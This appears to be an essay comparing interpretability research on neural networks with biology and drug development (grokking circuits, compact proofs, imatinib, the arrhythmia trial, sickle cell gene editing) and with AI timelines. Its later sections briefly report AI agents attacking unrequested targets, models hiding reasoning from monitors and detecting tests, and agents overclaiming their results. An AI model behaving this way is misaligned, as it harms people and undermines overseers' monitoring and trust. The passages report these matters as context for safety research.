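In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. That November, researchers at the Janelia campus in Virginia presented a model that connects a map of the nerve cord to a virtual body with 96 leg muscles. Xu Yue (2026), in the Chinese news report *Scientists use a brain map to predict the movements of a virtual fruit fly*, reports that when the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn while walking, neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to the one in living flies, and that activating those neurons directly made the virtual fly turn.

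The comparison with living neurons matters because realistic movement alone proves very little. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed this by connecting the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* to the body of a virtual fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked like a real fly, even though worms have no legs, and Tuthill and colleagues call it biologically meaningless. Some videos made with the new male map have a similar problem. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reports that a fly brain that seemed to play a rhythm game had been overtrained on one song and made little use of its visual input.

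A flexible interpretability tool can do the work itself in the same way.

### What the worm's diagram lacked and a network's file contains

Almost everything missing from the worm's diagram is available for a neural network. The model file gives the sign and exact strength of every connection, and there are no chemical signals acting outside those connections. Researchers can record activations without harming the network. Running the same prompt twice gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so they don't have to average over dozens of trials.

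Attention is a little like the worm's changes of state, because the positions in a text that exchange information vary with the prompt. But researchers can record attention too, even if attribution graphs do not explain it.

This makes the worm a weaker argument for skeptics than it first seems. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, but for most of that time they lacked measurements that anyone with a copy of an artificial network can make in an afternoon. A fairer test is a network small enough for researchers to observe on every possible input.

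### How a small network adds

On a clock, three hours after eleven is two. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer network to do this kind of addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network saw 30% of them in training. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it fairly suddenly learned to answer nearly all the others. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

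Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle, much as a clock face does:

a → (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113

The whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The network then uses a rule from school trigonometry to combine the two angles,

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

along with the matching rule for sines. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

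score(c) = cos w(a + b − c)

The score is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise, but on any single circle some wrong answers score 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k, because a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others.

The evidence for this was unusually strong. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and its predictions were slightly better than the network's own. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it a little. The explanation also covered the sudden jump. The circular mechanism had been growing gradually, and the jump came later, as the network shed what it had memorised.

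Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that similar networks could learn a different one. They fixed the attention so that the network could not use it to multiply, which the clock method requires. The new network also put numbers on circles, but it took the average of the two points instead of adding the angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction indicates which "slice", and so which answer, is correct. If the two numbers are on opposite sides, their average is near the centre and its direction says little. The scores include a factor for this:

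score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

In the pizza network, the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the formula predicts, but in the clock network it did not. Small changes to a network's size or attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used neither.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, but the clock formula still accounted for 75%. The incorrect formula fit quite well even though the data were complete and free of noise, so a researcher who expected a clock could easily have been fooled.

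*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, argues that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several partial clues together identify a number. If so, whether the networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

There was also a gap in the middle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that earlier studies had described what went into the network's MLP layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed what it did by running every possible input through it. Yip and colleagues found that in pizza networks, the neurons of this layer together approximate an integral:

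∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

Here φ runs around a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron handles one value of φ and contributes a thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to roughly the area under the curve, as in introductory calculus. The same explanation held for another 150 networks. It came almost two years after the announcement that the network, one of the simplest anyone studies, had been fully reverse engineered.

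### Turning an explanation into a proof

Yip and colleagues also used their explanation to prove a limit on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers. Such a proof is a demanding test of an explanation. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A better explanation should give a guarantee closer to the true accuracy, with less computation.

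In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation it takes to check such proofs. They used a different task, training 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The mechanism is simple. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number that gets the most attention. The researchers compared proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees.

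| What the proof relies on | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only running every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's separate pathways, each checked exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The pathways and more of how they work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of millions, but it also weakened the guarantee. These networks contain small, noise-like irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. They do almost no harm in practice, since the networks are right more than 99.9% of the time. But a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, and these worst cases build up from one component to the next. In some of the shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy was practically zero.

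Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves room for rare failures. The four numbers can form about 16.8 million different sequences, and the network could be wrong on nearly 800,000 of them and still meet the guarantee. A developer who wanted to rule out a dangerous response to one unusual prompt would need a guarantee that covers every input.

### What full access leaves to do

Researchers had full access to these small networks, so noise, lost specimens and slow experiments caused none of their difficulties. They still had to choose the right units for their analysis, and that choice can determine whether they end up with an explanation or a mess.

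Modular multiplication is the best example. Networks learned it as well as they learned addition, but they appeared to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this appearance came from the method of analysis. If you write each number as a power of the same base, you can multiply numbers by adding their exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which comes to 5. When the researchers analysed the network in terms of these exponents, they saw a few clear frequencies, as in addition. They'd had access to all the activations from the start, but they also needed to know which mathematics to try, and no textbook has a formula for a concept like flattery or deceit.

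Some people who have studied brains think neuroscientists have the advantage over interpretability researchers, because brains are more modular than neural networks. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, does much the same job in the same place in every person, and even in other species. The brain's long-distance wiring forms mostly before birth, so people can't hide fear from a scientist's electrodes by moving it to another region. Training, by contrast, can put a function anywhere in a network, spread it out or duplicate it, and retraining may put it somewhere else.

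This is a reasonable point about large brains, but the worm gives it less support. Emmons used an algorithm to divide the worm's nervous system into ten groups, and warns that the precise boundaries may be quite arbitrary. Almost all of the worm's neurons have more than one function. Artificial networks can have modules too. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, most of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer worked mainly with a single frequency, though nobody could have seen these groups without first looking for frequencies. Brains have a clearer advantage in that their parts stay the same from one individual to the next. Biologists can look for the AFD neuron in any worm, but Olah's car detector is in one particular network, so researchers would have to search again in a new model.

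Researchers no longer need to guess the right units in advance, as they did in the addition studies. Nanda and colleagues had to recognise trigonometry themselves, but in Goodfire's decomposition of a small language model, training found the pieces. Ho had named an earlier version of that method as one of his reasons for optimism. Researchers can also change what they study by training weight-sparse models, which have few connections, whereas no biologist can breed a worm with a fraction of the synapses and expect it to behave normally.

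Both advances extend interpretability from arithmetic to language, but the models are still far smaller than commercial ones. The Goodfire decomposition also had the same problem as the proofs, which is that an unexplained remainder can matter a great deal in the worst case even if it hardly matters on average. Removing the worst combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces ruined the model's output.

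The number of possible inputs is a harder problem, and better access can't reduce it. Researchers can check the explanation of the addition network against all 12,769 possible sums in moments. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Researchers can record everything the model does on any prompt they choose, but they can never test more than a tiny fraction of them.

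## A cancer drug and a heart drug as tests of partial knowledge

Doctors can't observe everything in a patient either, yet they treat many diseases successfully without fully understanding a single cell. The argument from biology depends on this, but people who make it naturally pick examples in which partial knowledge worked. We learn more by comparing a famous success, the leukaemia drug imatinib, with a famous failure, a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

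### One enzyme behind a leukaemia

Chronic myeloid leukaemia is a cancer of the cells that produce blood. It begins slowly, but without treatment it comes to resemble an acute leukaemia. In 1960, Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed that patients' cancer cells had an unusually short chromosome 22, now called the Philadelphia chromosome. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) traces the 41 years of research from that observation to an approved drug.

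In 1973, Janet Rowley showed that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped pieces. Researchers later found that the swap joins two genes, BCR and ABL, into one. ABL codes for a tyrosine kinase, an enzyme that passes on signals in the cell by attaching phosphate to other proteins. The normal enzyme can switch itself off, but the fused one lacks the part that does this, so it constantly drives the cell to multiply.

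Nearly every patient had the fused gene, yet many researchers thought it accompanied the disease without causing it. In 1990, separate laboratories showed in mice that the gene could cause leukaemia without any other cancer-causing change.

Even then, many people doubted that a drug could make use of this. Humans have about 90 tyrosine kinases, and some researchers thought no drug could block one without also blocking others that the body needs. Others thought cancer was too complex to treat by blocking a single enzyme. Skeptics now make much the same argument about neural networks.

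At the drug company Ciba-Geigy (now Novartis), chemists took one promising compound out of thousands and modified it to fit the pocket where the fused enzyme binds ATP. The resulting drug, imatinib, killed cells with the fused gene and spared cells of the same kind without it. Besides the fused enzyme, it also blocked two other kinases. In the first human trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 mg a day.

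A larger trial then randomly assigned 1,106 newly diagnosed patients to imatinib or to the standard treatment, interferon plus a chemotherapy drug. After 18 months, an estimated 76% of the imatinib group had no detectable cells with the Philadelphia chromosome, compared with 14.5% of the other group. Hochhaus, Larson and colleagues estimate in *Long-Term Outcomes of Imatinib Treatment for Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* (2017) that 83.3% of the imatinib group were alive after ten years. Ten-year survival with older chemotherapy had been 10 to 20%.

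That comparison has weaknesses. Two-thirds of the patients on the standard treatment switched to imatinib, typically within a year, so the trial cannot directly show how many lives the drug saved. The researchers also did not know whether 111 of the 553 patients in the imatinib group were still alive, but if all 111 had died on the day of their last contact, ten-year survival would still have been 64.4%. Comparisons with earlier patients can mislead because general care improves, but better care seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

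### How the cancer became resistant

Some patients relapsed while taking imatinib (earlier called STI-571), especially those with advanced disease. *Clinical resistance to STI-571 cancer therapy caused by BCR-ABL gene mutation* (2001) examined nine patients who had relapsed and found that the fused enzyme was active again in all of them. Mice without MyoD grow muscle with the help of a related gene, but these patients' cancer cells had not developed a similar way to grow without the enzyme.

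In six of the nine patients, a mutation had changed one amino acid in the enzyme from threonine to isoleucine. Imatinib normally forms a hydrogen bond with that threonine, so the mutation kept the drug from binding properly, while the enzyme still worked. Making the same change in the laboratory was enough to cause resistance. In the other three, the cancer cells had made extra copies of the fused gene.

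Researchers have since found more than 100 other resistance mutations, along with some resistance that does involve other signalling pathways. Because they knew the mechanism, they could look for drugs that fitted the altered enzyme. Dasatinib and nilotinib overcame most of the mutations but not the change from threonine to isoleucine. Chemists used computer models of the enzyme's structure to design ponatinib for that mutation, and US regulators approved it in 2012. Ponatinib worked, but it blocked arteries in some patients, and its makers had to suspend it temporarily. Asciminib, which US regulators approved in 2021, avoids the problem by attaching to a different part of the enzyme.

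Doctors could also measure whether treatment was working. Some patients with no visible Philadelphia chromosomes still had a few leukaemic cells and relapsed, so laboratories developed a more sensitive test that measures the fused gene's mRNA in the blood. In the imatinib trial, the mRNA had fallen to a thousandth of the standard starting level after 18 months in 164 patients. None of them died of leukaemia within ten years, compared with nine of the 89 patients whose level had not fallen that far.

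Imatinib worked even though nobody fully understood leukaemic cells. The cells depended so heavily on one enzyme that blocking it was enough to treat most patients, and doctors could check the result by counting cancer cells and, eventually, deaths.

### Fewer irregular beats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have frequent premature beats, in which the heart's lower chambers contract too early. Often they feel nothing. By the 1980s, studies had found that people with more of these beats were more likely to die, and that weaker pumping did not fully explain the difference.

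Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats by blocking the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were already taking one or the other for various rhythm problems, according to the cardiologist James Maloney in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing premature beats after a heart attack saves lives. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients while recording their heartbeats. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose premature beats had been adequately controlled to continue on a drug or take a placebo, so the comparison included only people in whom the drugs appeared to work.

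By the end of March 1989, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 assigned to a matching placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
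| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

An individual doctor would have struggled to notice this. A doctor treating a dozen such patients would have lost about one of them in ten months, and a death after a heart attack is hardly surprising. The recordings would also have shown the treatment controlling the premature beats.

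The investigators continued to test a third drug, moricizine, in a follow-up trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account, reports that they stopped this trial early too, because more patients on the drug died of heart disease in the first two weeks and the drug was unlikely to help later.

### What the cardiologists were missing

Doctors were right that the beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them. But they did not know whether the beats caused the deaths, and they underestimated the drugs' other effects.

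Muscle damaged by a heart attack can produce both harmless premature beats and fatal rhythms. The beats could therefore predict death without causing it, and suppressing them would leave the damage in place. Maloney pointed out that another class of drugs, beta blockers, improved survival in similar patients, apparently not by suppressing premature beats.

But the trial did not prove the beats were harmless. Encainide and flecainide might have prevented some deaths by suppressing the beats and caused more deaths in other ways. To separate these effects, researchers would need a way to suppress the beats without doing anything else to the heart.

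The usual explanation for the extra deaths is re-entry, in which an electrical wave travels round a loop of muscle and sets it off again instead of dying out. A heart cell that has just fired needs time to recover before it can fire again. As Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, explain, what matters is the length of muscle that is still recovering behind the front of the wave:

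wavelength = speed of the wave × recovery time

Re-entry is possible only when this length is shorter than the loop. Suppose a wave travels at 50 centimetres a second and the muscle takes a quarter of a second to recover. The wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so the wave can't circle a smaller loop. If the wave slows to 20 centimetres a second, the wavelength falls to 5 centimetres, and many more loops are large enough.

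Flecainide slows the wave. It also lengthens the recovery time somewhat, which should help, but Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that the slowing is more dangerous in muscle that is short of oxygen. Many of the trial's patients probably had such muscle, because most had joined within a month of a heart attack and over a third had not had treatment to restore the blood supply. A later analysis of the trial supports this. Heart attacks that leave no Q wave, a lasting mark on the electrocardiogram, are more likely to leave living muscle with a poor blood supply. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had this kind of heart attack, and by only 1.7 in the others.

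Re-entry is probably only part of the explanation. The drugs also seem to have increased other deaths from heart disease, as the table shows, and flecainide can weaken the heart's contractions.

Researchers also tested d-sotalol in similar patients. It lengthens the recovery time without slowing the wave, so it should have been safer. They had to stop that trial early as well, because 5.0% of the patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. A long recovery time can make heart cells fire again too soon, which starts a different dangerous rhythm. Lane and Tinker caution that the trial did not firmly establish this as the cause of the deaths. Still, the equation for re-entry was correct, and more patients died on a drug that should have helped according to it.

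### Why medicine relies on outcome trials

A marker can mislead even when it is closely tied to the cause of a disease. The newer leukaemia drugs clear the fused gene's mRNA faster and more thoroughly than imatinib, but none has improved overall survival when given as the first treatment. One likely reason is that patients on imatinib generally do well already, and those who don't can switch drugs. In the heart patients, survival got worse even though their marker improved.

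Regulators therefore usually want to see a drug tested in people, however well researchers understand its mechanism, and most candidates fail. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined published figures from 1963 to 2017 and found that about 91% of the drugs that entered human trials in the 2010s never reached the market, roughly the same as in the 1960s. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and they use the result to argue for such alternatives. But *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* found a similarly low success rate, with 13.8% of drug programmes that began human trials between 2000 and 2015 ending in approval.

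A drug can fail even when researchers were right about the biology. Companies abandon some drugs for commercial reasons, and a drug can hit its target but break down too quickly in the body. But Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes, mostly drugs that were unsafe or did not work well enough. Nearly all the candidates had looked promising in the laboratory and in animals.

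Biologists have therefore learned enough to act on, but that premise is incomplete. Partial knowledge helps researchers choose which drugs to try, and trials then eliminate most of them. Anyone who cites imatinib as evidence for interpretability is citing a drug that passed its trials. But skeptics cannot use the failed drugs to show that knowing the mechanism is useless, because without the work on the fused enzyme, researchers would have had no imatinib to try.

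Knowing a mechanism also helps doctors decide which patients a trial's result applies to. After the arrhythmia trial, doctors avoided flecainide in people with almost any structural heart disease. Karakasis and colleagues think this was too broad, because the danger seems to depend on oxygen-starved or badly scarred heart muscle. In several later studies, patients with stable coronary disease did not die more often on flecainide than on other drugs. But their doctors had chosen who received it, probably favouring healthier patients, so Karakasis and colleagues think these studies justify new trials rather than a change in practice.

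Outcome trials can also detect only fairly common harms. The arrhythmia trial could detect a rise in deaths from 3.5% to 8.3%. If a drug killed one patient in 10,000, a group of 755 would have only about a 7% chance of including even one such death.

Suppressing a feature in a language model resembles suppressing premature heartbeats. Researchers have suppressed features linked to bad behaviour in real models, but such a feature might accompany the behaviour without causing it, or suppressing the feature might do harm elsewhere. The heart trial is not evidence about what happens in models.

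## Sickle cell disease and the time from mechanism to treatment

Regulators approved imatinib 41 years after two scientists noticed an unusually short chromosome. Someone can accept that partial knowledge saves lives and still object that treatments take too long to arrive. Biologists have had generations to develop them, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Sickle cell disease is a hard case for defenders of interpretability, because biologists had found its exact cause by 1957 but regulators didn't approve a gene-editing treatment until 2023.

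### A known cause and a long wait

In people with sickle cell disease, red blood cells stiffen into crescents after giving up their oxygen. The stiff cells block small blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain and gradually damaging the organs. In 1949, Linus Pauling and three colleagues published *Sickle Cell Anemia, a Molecular Disease*, the first paper to trace a disease to an abnormal protein. They had placed haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, in an electric field and found that patients' haemoglobin moved differently from other people's.

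Vernon Ingram found the difference between normal and sickle-cell haemoglobin in Cambridge in 1956 and 1957. He cut haemoglobin into about 30 fragments with an enzyme and separated them on paper. One fragment from the patients' haemoglobin ended up in a different place, and in that fragment a single amino acid had changed from glutamic acid to valine. Interpretability researchers can rarely describe the cause of a large model's behaviour that precisely.

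Ingram's discovery did not lead directly to a treatment. US regulators approved the first drug for the disease, hydroxyurea, in 1998, and it grew out of an observation that predated Ingram's work. In 1948, Janet Watson, a New York doctor, had noticed that newborn babies with the disease have few sickled cells. She suspected that fetal haemoglobin, which babies make before birth and for some months afterwards, was protecting them. Hydroxyurea makes adults produce more of it. In a trial published in 1995, the typical patient on the drug had 2.5 painful crises a year, compared with 4.5 for the typical patient on placebo.

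Gene editing for sickle cell disease is based on the same clue. In 2008, researchers showed that a gene called BCL11A reduces the production of fetal haemoglobin after birth. They had found the gene by comparing the DNA of people who make different amounts of fetal haemoglobin, which required the human genome sequence and a cheap way to read hundreds of thousands of positions in it. In 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned a bacterial defence system into CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A year later, another group found a stretch of DNA that increases BCL11A activity in developing red blood cells. Cutting it would reduce the gene's activity in those cells without affecting it elsewhere in the body.

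The resulting treatment is called Casgevy. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, a laboratory cuts that stretch of DNA, and doctors return the edited cells after chemotherapy has cleared the bone marrow. The treatment leaves Ingram's mutation in place. British regulators approved Casgevy in November 2023, and American regulators approved it in December. Of the 31 patients whom the American regulators could assess, 29 had gone at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

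The 74 years from Pauling to Casgevy overstate how long patients waited for any help. In 1986, a trial in 215 young children ended early because daily penicillin had cut serious pneumococcal infections by 84%. Doctors had to know that the disease damages the spleen and so leaves small children open to infection, but they didn't need to know about the amino acid. Rough knowledge of how the disease harms children therefore helped patients sooner than exact knowledge of its cause.

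### Delays that software would share

Most of what held up Casgevy has no counterpart in a neural network.

| What took the time | Sickle cell disease | A neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parts | Ingram had to invent a way to find one changed amino acid, and biologists first isolated the gene in the 1970s. | Every weight is in the model's file. |
| Changing a part | Precise, convenient gene editing arrived in 2012. | Researchers can change any weight or activation at once. |
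| Delivering the change | Each patient needs chemotherapy and a transplant of their own edited cells. | A company edits one file and replaces every copy. |
| Watching for harm | Doctors followed patients for years. | Researchers can run millions of prompts in days, though only prompts that someone has thought of. |
| Knowing what to change | BCL11A's role became clear 60 years after Watson's clue. | Researchers still have to find the right mechanism. |

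Of the 74 years, 59 came before the work on BCL11A and 15 after it. Comparable work on software would avoid most of the 15. It would also avoid a good part of the 59, since biologists spent much of that period without instruments for reading genes. It is hard to say how much would remain, because nobody can separate the years spent waiting for instruments from the years spent without the right idea.

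A lack of money also delayed treatment, and it can delay research on software too. In the United States, where most patients are Black, sickle cell disease received little research funding until Congress passed a law about it in 1972. Amodei makes a milder complaint about interpretability. He thinks it is arguably more important than the constant stream of new models but gets less attention.

AI will probably widen the gap between the two fields for a while, because interpretability research involves no laboratory bench work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less at the bench.

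### Amodei's dates

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, contains two target dates. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that a true "MRI for AI", a scan able to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If he had been right about both, the scan would have come at least three years after the AI that most needed it.

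He called this a race between interpretability and model intelligence, but one that doesn't have to be won outright, because each advance lets researchers diagnose a little more. He wanted more researchers in the field, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He argued that the export controls might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

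By September 2026 Amodei was asking directly for time to understand AI models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a real reversal. Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him calling that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

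Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of networks towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to work out why models have misbehaved in notable ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

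These are reasons to want better tools, but they are not evidence that the tools are nearly reliable. Investigating an incident is also closer to treating a visibly ill patient than to scanning a healthy one. The new programme is compatible with the 2027 goal, but it is more modest than the old hope of understanding everything, and it gives up some long-term research because the need is now urgent. This shift is roughly what we would expect if the objection about time is right.

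### How fast the models are changing

The best public evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

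The figure depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

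Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. The two companies may really differ, or one may have started later. They also measured different things, so the reports do not directly contradict each other.

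New models would arrive far faster than new treatments for sickle cell disease did, even if AI development hadn't accelerated. The acceleration matters because Amodei made his forecasts in April 2025, before most of it had happened. If model development doubled its pace while interpretability research didn't speed up, then by the time the scan he forecast was ready, models would have advanced twice as far as they would have at the old pace.

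### Experiments that take minutes

Defenders of the analogy can reply that interpretability experiments are much faster than clinical trials. Researchers can replace a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and see the new answer in seconds, whereas each patient in the Casgevy trial had to go a year without a crisis to count as a success.

That is true of single experiments, but researchers also have to work out what the results mean. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. The addition network is a better example. Every experiment on it finishes in moments, so nearly the only delay left was the time researchers needed to think, and they still took almost two years to explain its middle layer.

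*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that large networks are probably computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. On this view, easy access to a network's internals would make interpretability research only moderately faster than neuroscience. The essay cites the Human Brain Project, which cost $1.6 billion and failed to produce a causally accurate model of a brain, as a warning.

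One reader replied that irreducibility rules out detailed predictions, but that coarse ones may still require little computation. Anyone who roughly knows how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win at chess, even though nobody can predict its next move without running it. Researchers might likewise discover that a model keeps checking whether it is in a test, without being able to predict what it will do next. The reader's argument is stronger than the essay's, because safety researchers mostly want coarse facts, and the essay bases its estimate of a "moderate" speed-up on a comparison with neuroscience rather than on any measurement of interpretability research. But a coarse fact can still take years to find, as the role of BCL11A did.

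### Can AI do the thinking?

If ideas are the bottleneck, the obvious hope is that AI will supply them. Economists' models of research suggest that interpretability could benefit more than most fields. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple one in which researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally:

speed of discovery ∝ labour^½ × computing power^½

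Doubling the speed without extra computing power then takes four times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, estimates that AI must now be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, partly because each new idea is harder to find than the last. With equal exponents, ten times the labour gives only 3.2 times the speed. If interpretability experiments need so little computing power that labour has an exponent of 0.8, it gives 6.3 times the speed. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but it shows why automated researchers would speed up the work more when experiments need less computing power.

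The results so far are uneven. Language models already label features and group the nodes of attribution graphs. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an AI agent that had interpretability tools, among others, and played an auditing game on its own. It found the planted problem in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. By April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents that clearly outperformed human researchers on one problem in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, reprinted by Fred Talks, 2026).

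Open-ended discovery has gone less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time. According to the subtitle, AI cannot yet automate the research "but it will claim otherwise".

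That warning is more serious for interpretability than for most research. When an agent proposes a better training method, someone can train a model and see whether the score goes up. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks like this. The usual automatic score is weaker evidence for an agent's explanation of a circuit, because it may be nearly as high for a feature from a network with random weights. Automated researchers could produce many plausible labels in an afternoon, and people would need better tests to find out which are true. The natural choice is to test whether a label predicts the result of an intervention, which agents can do with few resources.

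The same AI also speeds up the development of new models. Suppose it doubles the pace of both. Amodei's five to ten years would shrink to two and a half to five, but the models would improve as much in that shorter time as they would have in the longer one. Interpretability would reach its goal sooner but be just as far behind the models. Automation helps interpretability catch up only if it speeds up interpretability more than model development, or if companies slow model development down. A company could do the first by giving its agents more interpretability work, and Amodei now argues for the second.

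### Findings and the next model

Ingram's 1957 result has not gone out of date, because the sickle cell mutation has not changed. But a result about Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a model from October 2024, and researchers may have to repeat their experiments on every new model. This is the best objection to the point about fast experiments. Amodei came close to making it when he wrote, in Ball's account, that studying the alignment risks of 2023 models felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

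The rejoinder overstates how stable biology is. Leukaemia cells developed mutations that kept imatinib from binding, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. But a resistant enzyme differs from the original by an amino acid or so, and doctors know which enzyme to examine, whereas a new language model usually has entirely new weights.

Findings transfer best between closely related models. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model often worked well on its chat version too, though one small Gemma model was an exception. Such transfer is useful when a company updates a model without retraining it from scratch.

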